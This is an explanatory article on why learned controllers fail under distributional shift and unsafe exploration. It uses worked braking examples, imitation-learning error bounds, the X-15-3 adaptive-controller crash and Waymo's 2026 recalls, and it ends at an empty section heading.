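# Distributional shift and unbounded exploration as causes of catastrophic failure in learned controllers

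## Learned controllers, feedback and catastrophic failure

A controller is a program or circuit that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action for it. Cruise control reads a car's speed and sets the throttle, and a drone's flight controller reads the aircraft's tilt and sets the speed of each rotor. Engineers have traditionally derived the rule for choosing actions by hand from a mathematical model of the machine. A learned controller, also called a data-driven controller, gets its rule from recorded data or from trial and error. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning appeals most where the right behaviour is hard to write down but easy to score. It also points out that a good score in training guarantees nothing about the resulting controller.

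Learned controllers can fail badly when they meet conditions their training did not cover (distributional shift) or when they reach a dangerous state while trying out actions in order to learn (exploration). Tests alone cannot rule out these failures, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), so some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety before a controller goes into use.

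### The closed loop

Take a car on a straight road with a stopped lorry ahead of it. The state, written x, is the set of numbers that describes the system well enough to predict what happens next. Here two numbers will do: the gap to the lorry and the car's speed. The action, u, is the acceleration that the controller orders, with negative values for braking. The policy, π, is the function that turns a state into an action. It may be a one-line rule (brake fully when the gap drops below 40 m) or a large neural network. The dynamics, f, are the rule by which the present state and action determine the next state. Together they make a loop:

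x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t))

The letter t counts decisions. If the controller decides ten times a second, and the car holds each acceleration until the next decision, then in metres and seconds the dynamics of the moving car are

gap(t+1) = gap(t) − 0.1 · speed(t) − 0.005 · u(t)

speed(t+1) = speed(t) + 0.1 · u(t)

Real machines are less predictable, so the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives f a further input for random disturbances such as noise, and splits f into a part the engineer knows beforehand and a part that must be learned from data.

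A controller and the system it controls form a closed loop, because each action changes the states that the controller receives next. If a controller brakes a car too late, for example, it must make its next decision with the car closer to a lorry ahead and moving faster than it should be. An image classifier that labels a cat as a dog does not change the next photograph it receives.

Training also needs a reward, a number that scores success at each step, for example by progress made. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, and the return is the sum of those rewards. Many methods use an infinite horizon and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty for a crash ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value.

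### How controllers learn

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations so that, in each recorded state, it gives roughly the action the expert took. This avoids the need to design a reward, but the policy depends heavily on what the expert happened to do. For example, if a careful driver always brakes 60 m from an obstacle, the demonstrations don't show what to do at 30 m. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this dependence on training data as a limitation of all learned feedback control, including imitation learning.

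Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of logged states, the actions that an earlier controller took in them, and the rewards that followed. The aim is to improve on the earlier controller without interacting with the system during training. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even a mixture of good and bad driving can be useful, since picking out the good stretches already yields an improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the approach when exploration is dangerous, slow or expensive, and adds that its safety depends on how well the data cover the situations that matter. A policy that improves on the logs must at some point act differently from them, and it may then enter states that the logs don't cover. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this difference between the new policy and the old one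 the key challenge of the method.

In online reinforcement learning, or trial and error, the controller acts, records the reward, and adjusts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns. It has to explore, because it gets no evidence about the effects of actions it never tries. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. At ten decisions a second and ε = 0.05, the controller takes a random action every two seconds on average. A bad action in a simulator wastes only computing time, but on hardware it can break the robot or injure somebody. Brunke and colleagues therefore want safety guarantees during learning as well as for the finished policy.

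### States that are already lost

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s (72 km/h) stops in 2.5 seconds and travels 25 m.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 26 m from the lorry, with no room to swerve. Full braking would stop it 1 m short of the lorry. If the policy coasts for one more 0.1 s tick, the car is 24 m away, still at 20 m/s, and no action can prevent the collision. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the lorry two seconds later at 4 m/s.

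The unsafe set is the set of states that count as failure, here every state with a gap of zero or less. The losing set contains the unsafe set and every state from which no sequence of actions can be guaranteed to avoid it. For this car, that means every state in which the gap is no larger than speed²/16. Roboticists have other names for the losing set. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) points out that the region grows with the square of the speed. At 40 m/s, the example car needs 100 m. *Inevitable collision states* extends the idea to moving obstacles. Control theorists instead define the opposite set, the viability kernel, which contains the states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A trajectory can stay in the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within a finite time (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Value Functions*).

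The mistake therefore comes before the crash, sometimes long before. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) identifies the catastrophic error as the action that makes the unsafe state unavoidable. A safety check that tested only whether the next state is a collision would approve the decision to coast at 26 m and the nineteen decisions after it. It would first reject an action on the last tick, when the car is a few tens of centimetres from the lorry.

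A better check would compare the next state with the losing set, but that requires knowing the set. A short formula gives it for the car, but nobody has such a formula for most machines. LaValle saw no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is lost, and Kresse and colleagues add that the exact problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems, so no algorithm can settle every case.

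A failure is catastrophic if nobody can undo it and later good performance cannot make up for it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A catastrophe does not have to be large-scale. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) counts a serious medical error as one, along with an attack on critical infrastructure. Whether a failure is catastrophic depends on whether a reset is possible. A collision that would be a catastrophe on the road is a minor event in a simulator, because the program can put the car back at the start. In both papers, Plaut and colleagues criticize nearly all of learning theory for assuming that errors are recoverable.

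### What an average hides

Most reinforcement learning maximises expected return, the average over all possible outcomes. A cautious driving policy might earn 10 points a trip and never crash, while a fast one earns 12 points a trip but crashes on one trip in a thousand. A crash scores −1,000, which outweighs the points from more than eighty ordinary trips.

| | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
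| Score of an ordinary trip | 10 | 12 |
| Crashes | none | 1 trip in 1,000 |
| Average score per trip | 10 | 10.99 |
| Average over the worst 1% of trips | 10 | −89.2 |
| Chance of 1,000 trips without a crash | 100% | 37% |

The fast policy averages 0.999 × 12 − 0.001 × 1,000, or 10.99, so a program that maximises expected return will choose it. Over a thousand trips, however, it is more likely than not to crash at least once. *R2L* (2025) warns that a policy can do well on average and still be highly unreliable, and describes risk-sensitive alternatives, one of which maximises the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. The cautious policy is much better by that measure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards, which gives the chance of getting through the whole run. For the fast policy, that product approaches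 zero as the number of trips grows, however many points the policy collects.

Increasing the penalty for a crash can fix this. At −2,000, the fast policy averages 9.99 and no longer has the highest average. Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove that, for systems without random disturbances, any sufficiently large finite penalty makes the best controller safe wherever safety is possible, without making it worse at the original task. The problem is therefore due more to setting the penalty too low than to averaging itself.

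But the designer seldom knows the right penalty. According to the same paper, the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute, and an arbitrarily large one can hamper exploration and make the problem harder to solve numerically. The theorem also describes the optimal controller, which training may never reach. It does not hold exactly for the popular methods that add a bonus for randomness in the policy. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with these methods no finite penalty reproduces the safe optimum exactly, although a large enough one comes as close as desired. Nor does a penalty protect the controller while it is still learning, since it may have to crash to receive the penalty at all.

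### Two causes of failure

The standard statement of the problem is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Some arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Two others, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, can arise even when the objective is correct, because the training data or the model is inadequate. The paper treats these two separately and illustrates both with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot can experiment with ways to mop, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor.

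The training distribution is the collection of states, actions and dynamics, with their frequencies, on which the controller was trained. Distributional shift is any difference between this distribution and what the controller meets in use. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) observes that learned controllers usually rest on the assumption that the two match. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that even small changes to the environment can be enough for catastrophic failure. Suppose the example car learned on dry roads to start braking at 30 m. On a wet road that halves its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 m, so it is in the losing set before it starts braking. The policy may not detect the change. Amodei and colleagues stress that a system outside its training distribution often performs poorly while its confidence stays high.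 A controller can also cause the shift itself, when small errors carry it into states absent from its training data.

Exploration is dangerous for a different reason. The controller takes an action precisely because its effects are not yet known. Exploration is unbounded when nothing enforces a limit on the states it may reach, however small the actions are. Brunke and colleagues define limits on states separately from limits on inputs, and the car shows why. If every exploratory action is clipped to at most 1 m/s² in either direction, 20 seconds of acceleration from rest still bring the car to 20 m/s. Because the clip also limits braking, the car then needs 200 m to stop instead of 25 m, which makes the losing set larger.

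Clipping can be useful when weaker actions do less damage. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) limited the torque of a robot arm's motors while it adapted to a new environment, and raised the limit only as the arm's record of violations allowed. They assumed that an arm using less torque does less damage when something goes wrong, which is reasonable for collisions. Their method caps the expected damage but does not prevent the arm from entering states that violate the safety constraint. They say they consider such violations impossible to avoid entirely.

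Amodei and colleagues use the term "bounded exploration" for limiting the states a controller can explore. In their example, a quadcopter stays far enough from the ground that a human or a backup policy has time to rescue it from any manoeuvre. Closer to the ground, a designer can program a fixed climbing routine that overrides the learner. They argue that such a routine works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them beforehand, which is unlikely for a controller that runs a power grid.

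The usual way to avoid the danger is to explore somewhere harmless, such as a simulator or a fenced-off area. But Held and colleagues describe how a robot meant to work beside people will probably train in a space without them, so however safely it learns there, it will be outside its training distribution when it starts work.

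## When the world differs from the training conditions

A robot that trains in an empty room and then works among people meets an external shift, a distributional shift that comes from the world rather than from the controller's own actions. The policy is the same as at the end of training, but there may be changes in the dynamics (a wet road, a heavier load), the sensing (a dirty lens, a dead sensor) or the kinds of situation that come up. A controller trained in a simulator can meet all of these changes at once when it moves to hardware.

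### A dry-road policy on a wet road

The example car, which learned on dry roads to brake fully at a gap of 30 m, stops from 20 m/s with 5 m to spare. On the wet road, with its braking halved to 4 m/s², it hits the lorry. A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d takes 2ad off the square of its speed, so it reaches the lorry at

√(20² − 2 · 4 · 30) = √(400 − 240) ≈ 12.6 m/s

or about 46 km/h. The spare 5 m covers a loss of one sixth of the braking, down to about 6.7 m/s². Beyond that point the speed of the collision rises steeply.

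| Full braking | Result of braking at 30 m |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | Stops 5 m short |
| 7 m/s² | Stops 1.4 m short |
| 6 m/s² | Hits the lorry at 6.3 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | Hits the lorry at 10 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | Hits the lorry at 12.6 m/s |

The policy makes its mistake on an input that came up in every training run, a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s. The policy is a function of those two numbers, so it must choose the same action on both roads. In training, the two numbers were enough to predict the next state because the road's grip never varied, but they are not enough on the wet road.

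The car reaches unfamiliar states only after it starts braking. Ten metres from the lorry, it is travelling at 15.5 m/s instead of the 8.9 m/s it would be doing on a dry road. A program that compared the car's speed with the expected speed could detect the difference after one tick of braking, because the car slows by 0.4 m/s rather than 0.8 m/s. By then it is too late to avoid a crash, because the car entered the wet road's losing set at a gap of 50 m, one second before it began braking.

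A designer can train the policy on many different roads, for example by varying a simulator's settings at random during training, which roboticists call domain randomisation. But if the car cannot measure the grip, it must brake more than 50 m from the lorry to be safe on both roads, and on a dry road it then stops at least 25 m short. On ice that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, so it will still crash if the designer left ice out of the training.

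### Sensors and simulators

If the car is back on the dry road, with its dynamics unchanged, but its distance sensor reads 6 m too long, the policy brakes when the reading is 30 m and the true gap is 24 m. The car then hits the lorry at 4 m/s.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, created shifts of this kind for a simulated model racing car. A neural network steers the car along a corridor 1.5 m wide, using 21 laser distance readings. The researchers removed three or five of the readings, or added random noise to them. They also took a second simulated car, which had trained with one other vehicle on the track, and tested it with up to five others, leaving its sensors and dynamics unchanged.

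A simulator often differs from the real machine in details that its programmers left out. Suppose the simulated brakes act instantly, while the real ones take 0.3 s to engage. The real car covers another 6 m at full speed, so it too hits the lorry at 4 m/s.

Engineers had trouble with this gap long before they used neural networks. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight. A gain here is how many degrees the controller moves the tail surfaces for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. The gain needs to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but in dense air the same gain makes the aircraft overcorrect and oscillate. The MH-96 raised the gain until a small oscillation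 appeared, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It did this without measuring air density.

The designers had tried the idea in computer studies and on an F-101 aircraft. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the first difficulties appeared when they connected the electronics to a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. Its linkages had much more play than those of the F-101, so small movements of the controller did not reach the tail. This hid the oscillation that the MH-96 relied on, and the gain could stay too high as the aircraft descended into denser air. When a disturbance was large enough to take up the play, the controls shook hard enough for the pilot to feel it in the stick.

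The engineers fixed this by slowing the MH-96's actuators and making it cut the gain faster. Another problem appeared only in flight, when a simpler controller on the X-15 made the tail vibrate at its natural frequency. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so it needed a filter to block that frequency. The filter delayed the control signal, which made a different kind of oscillation more likely, and the engineers had to compromise by lowering the whole range of gains.

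### Neural networks beyond their training data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. In imitation learning, training might adjust the weights to reduce the average squared error over N recorded examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ (π_θ(x_i) − u_i)²

Here x_i is a recorded state and u_i is the action the expert took in it. The sum includes only recorded states, so two networks that choose the same actions in those states have the same loss, even if one brakes and the other accelerates everywhere else. This seldom matters between closely spaced examples, where trained networks tend to vary smoothly. Outside the range of the data, the output depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the path training took.

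A network might learn to estimate stopping distance from speed using dry-road data from 0 to 20 m/s, where the true distance in metres is speed²/16. Many networks use simple units called ReLUs, which make the output a chain of straight segments. If the segment at 20 m/s matches the true curve's slope there, which is 2.5 m for each extra m/s, and continues without bending, the network predicts 25 + 20 × 2.5 = 75 m at 40 m/s. The car actually needs 100 m. The network could be almost perfect over the training range and still make this error, and test data from the same range would not reveal it.

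A network's confidence may not reveal that an input differs from its training data. Suppose a network estimates whether a road is dry from the brightness b of a camera image. It trained on overcast days, when b ranged from 0 to 100 and wet roads looked dark. It computes a score z = 0.1 · (b − 50) and converts it to a probability that the road is dry, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At b = 100, the probability is 99.3%. One evening, low sun glares off a wet road and b reaches 200. The score rises to 15, and the network gives a 99.99997% probability that the road is dry. Its confidence grows as b moves away from 50, so it can be highest at brightness levels that never appeared in training.

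Lin and colleagues measured how much networks get worse under the shifts described above. The networks predicted a car's position over the next five steps from its recent movements, but did not control the car. Removing five laser readings changed how the model car drove, and the average error in its predicted position rose from 0.052 to 0.103. On the race track, increasing the number of other vehicles from one to as many as five raised the error from 0.332 to 0.634.

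When Lin and colleagues trained the race-track network further on data from the new conditions, its error fell to 0.268, lower than it had been with one vehicle. This suggests that the error had risen mostly because the network lacked training data for heavy traffic, not because heavy traffic is harder to predict. For the model car with five missing readings, further training recovered less of the loss, bringing the error down to 0.081.

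### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

An unconstrained output can still be good, and a closed loop can often correct a poor action at the next step. Yet many safety systems treat an unfamiliar input as a sign of danger. Lin and colleagues tested that assumption on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. A run fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

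They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, by reinforcement learning. Then they varied gravity, the length of the pole and its mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps at each setting. They recorded:

- the number of steps within the limits, up to 20
- the smallest safety margin during the run, which is the lower of 12 minus the pole's tilt and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre
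- the likelihood of the run, which measures how closely the sequence of states resembled sequences from the training environment.

For example, if the worst moment of a run has the pole at 3 degrees and the cart 0.4 units from the centre, the two margins are 9 and 2.0, and the run scores 2.0. A negative score means the run broke a limit.

The likelihood peaked only at the training settings. At many others it dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high, so the network was keeping the pole up even in unfamiliar states. Changing the pole's mass did little harm on average, but stronger gravity and a certain range of pole lengths did hurt performance. The likelihood was therefore a poor guide to whether the controller would fail.

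The experiment is small. In the usual version of the cart-pole, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds, so a pole that would have fallen after a full second could count as safe. The results are also averages over 100 runs, which can hide an occasional failure. But they still show that unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to unsafe outcomes. In the opposite case, the car on the wet road was already bound to crash while its input was entirely familiar. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would go off needlessly on many cart-pole runs and too late on the wet road, which is why Lin and colleagues prefer to predict violations of the safety limits directly.

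### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15-3 crashed on November 15, 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, adjusted its gains by a rule that engineers had written, using a signal from the aircraft that became unreliable on this flight. The crash was not a reinforcement learning failure, because the MH-96 had no training data and no reward.

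Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, set out the sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15-3 at 45,000 ft (14 km) |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | He starts rocking the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose begins to drift right |
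| 10:32:51 | The aircraft passes its peak, at about 261,000 ft (80 km) |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to oscillate and swings the control surfaces to their limits at full speed |
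| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The MH-96 affected the flight both before and after the spin. It treated oscillation in its own control signal as a sign that the gain was too high, and electrical noise could look like oscillation. NASA's 1971 report includes a flight recording in which noise lowered the gains so much that the pilot switched from the automatic rockets to the manual ones. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance and very probably could not recognise the problem.

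After the spin, the MH-96's gain was too high. NASA explains how this could happen using two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large commands drove the electronics to their limits, which masked the oscillation that the MH-96 was supposed to detect. The MH-96 therefore raised the gain when it should have lowered it, and the oscillation grew until the actuators could move no faster. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when one used all the available movement, none was left for the other. NASA reports that the same loss of control occurred immediately after Adams recovered from the spin, and that the aircraft's motions continued until they exceeded its structural limits.

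Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the MH-96's oscillations, but they trace the accident to the electrical disturbance, which came from experimental equipment that managers had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. Neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. Controllers were still telling him that he was in good shape 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They also think the final oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

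In an earlier analysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) put more weight on the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. They conclude that the fault changed the dynamics too much for the MH-96 to handle, even with its adjustable gains. With a modern adaptive controller that allows for actuator limits, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault.

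They also say that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with the modern controller, but one simulated fault is weak support for that claim. The 80% figure was their assumption. They worked from the radio transcript, without flight recordings, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, had reconstructed flight data, and they trace the loss to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that also misled the pilot. That account has better evidence. The adaptive controller was the immediate cause of the breakup and made an earlier fault harder to handle, but it did not start the accident.

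### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's recall reports are therefore its own account of what its cars did.

The first recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to cross on a faster road. On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected such a flood on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

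Waymo did not report whether the car had seen too few floods in training, and it left the field for the cause of the defect blank. The car did detect the water, so the error lay at least partly in how it responded. Waymo did not say whether a learned component or a hand-written rule produced that response. As an interim remedy, it kept the cars away from places and weather in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road. This reduces the distributional shift the controller can meet but does not change how it would behave in a flood.

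The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. On six occasions in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

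Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A recognition failure could be a case of distributional shift. Wrong priorities could come from a mistake in the objective or in a hand-written rule, and would then have nothing to do with unfamiliar conditions. Waymo again left the cause field blank, so the report doesn't show which explanation is right. Like the X-15-3 crash, the two recalls can't count as pure reinforcement learning failures, because a driving system has many components and Waymo did not identify the ones at fault or describe how it had built them.

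In June, Waymo installed software meant to improve recognition and priorities, and to slow its cars when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning the cars to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three of them drove into a construction zone again, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the new incidents followed Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

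Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into such lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report giving the number of vehicles as 3,871, the same as in June. The June software evidently did not eliminate the behaviour, though Waymo has not publicly established whether the November entries had the same cause as those in May. The company was still developing a remedy in late November and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

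## How small errors carry a controller away from its training data

A controller can leave its training distribution even when its environment has not changed. In a closed loop, a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the policy is less reliable and may make a larger error that takes it further from the data. This is policy-induced shift, and researchers call the build-up of errors compounding error. The effect is easiest to study in imitation learning, where the demonstrations contain only the states the expert reached. The policy drifts into other states by accident, although an optimiser can also steer towards them.

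### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and put out a steering direction. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images. In *ALVINN*, he warned that a network learning from real driving would need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

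In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a network that learned to drive a van by copying a person who drove it for about five minutes. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of steering back to it. At the van's top speed of 20 mph, a one-degree heading error moves it sideways by about 16 cm every second. Within several seconds, the camera would show a view of the road unlike any in the network's training data.

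Pomerleau trained ALVINN to recover from errors by creating the missing examples artificially. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 m to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. The finished ALVINN drove stretches of up to half a mile. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a simpler version that only shifted the images sideways, in steps of 0.25 m, seven to each side.

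The method depends on knowing which mistakes to simulate and the right response to each. That is easy for a van slightly off centre on an empty road, but harder in traffic. The Register (2018) reported that a Waymo network trained on the equivalent of 30 million driving examples still behaved poorly when its developers disturbed its path or put it close to a collision. It also sometimes got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. People seldom veer off course or crash, so even a huge set of recordings contains few examples of either.

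### Why the cost can grow with the square of time

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives an upper bound on the extra penalty that a learned policy can accumulate, compared with the expert, as its errors compound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step has a penalty from 0 (no problem) to 1 (complete failure). Let ε_t be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in the states that the expert visits. The average of ε_t over all T steps is ε, the error rate that an ordinary test on held-out demonstrations would measure.

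1. Until its first mistake, the learned policy has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is in a state that the expert would have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that mistake, the policy may be in states for which it has no data. At worst, it fails at step t and at every later step, which costs T − t + 1. This is never more than T.
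3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σ ε_t · T. The ε_t add up to εT, so the total is at most εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If a mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most εT, or 0.1.

The policy reaches the full 10 if it makes all its mistakes on the first step, because it then goes wrong at the start of one run in ten and loses all 100 steps of that run. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the worst case is about 5, which still grows with the square of the run length T. For a run of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, εT is 1 but εT² is 1,000, so the bound no longer rules out failure at every step.

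Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow this fast. This is still a worst case, and a policy that can recover from its mistakes will do much better. Its error rate on the expert's states does not show whether it can recover.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

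The same paper introduces DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing data by letting the learned policy make its own mistakes.

1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The learned policy performs the task. The expert labels each state it reaches with the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
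4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can control a random share of the steps, so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in states a better one would never reach.

The benefit comes from measuring the error rate in the states that the learned policy visits. Let ε now stand for that rate, and let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uεT. With u = 5, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.5, and it grows in proportion to T.

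DAgger does not always remove the quadratic growth. If a mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T and the bound is εT² again. The example car makes such a mistake when it coasts past its last chance to brake, because an expert's label cannot help it once it is in the losing set. The guarantee also requires a policy class flexible enough to match the expert in all the collected states, and a number of rounds that grows with T.

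Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A simple linear policy steered five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. When it learned only from a human player's laps, training on more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the policy stopped falling off. A policy trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

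In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it would get stuck against an obstacle with no example of how to get out. More demonstrations did not help. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same way, but the expert labelled those situations with the correct action, and the policies learned to escape. The best one travelled an average of about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

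Mistakes in a game do no harm because the game can restart. On a real road, DAgger would have to let an unreliable policy drive to find out where it goes wrong, which is a form of exploration. Each round of training also changes which states the policy visits, so an error rate or safety guarantee established for one version may not hold for the next.

### When deviations shrink and when they grow

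Ross and Bagnell's bound counts mistakes, which works well when the policy chooses among a few buttons. But a steering angle can take any value, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. If 2.001 degrees counts as a mistake when the expert chose 2, then ε is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even when the policy's average error is arbitrarily small. For continuous actions, the outcome depends on the size of each error and how the closed loop propagates it.

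Suppose e(t) is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and the policy adds an error of 1 cm at every step. Between steps, the closed loop multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.01

Starting from zero, the deviation after t steps is 0.01 · (a^t − 1)/(a − 1) for any a other than 1.

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.16 m |
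| 20 | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.57 m |
| 50 | 0.099 m | 0.50 m | 11.6 m |

With a = 0.9, the deviation stays below 0.1 m, because at that distance the loop removes 1 cm per step, as much as the policy adds. With a = 1.1, the car is 11.6 m off after 50 steps (five seconds). Halving the imitation error to 0.5 cm per step delays this by only about seven steps.

The factor a depends partly on the policy. Suppose the car's own dynamics multiply a deviation by 1.1 and the expert responds to a deviation x with the correction −0.2x, so a = 0.9. If the expert starts in the centre and stays there, every recorded state is x = 0 and every recorded action is 0. A policy that never corrects fits these data perfectly but leaves a at 1.1.

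### Exponential growth in stable systems

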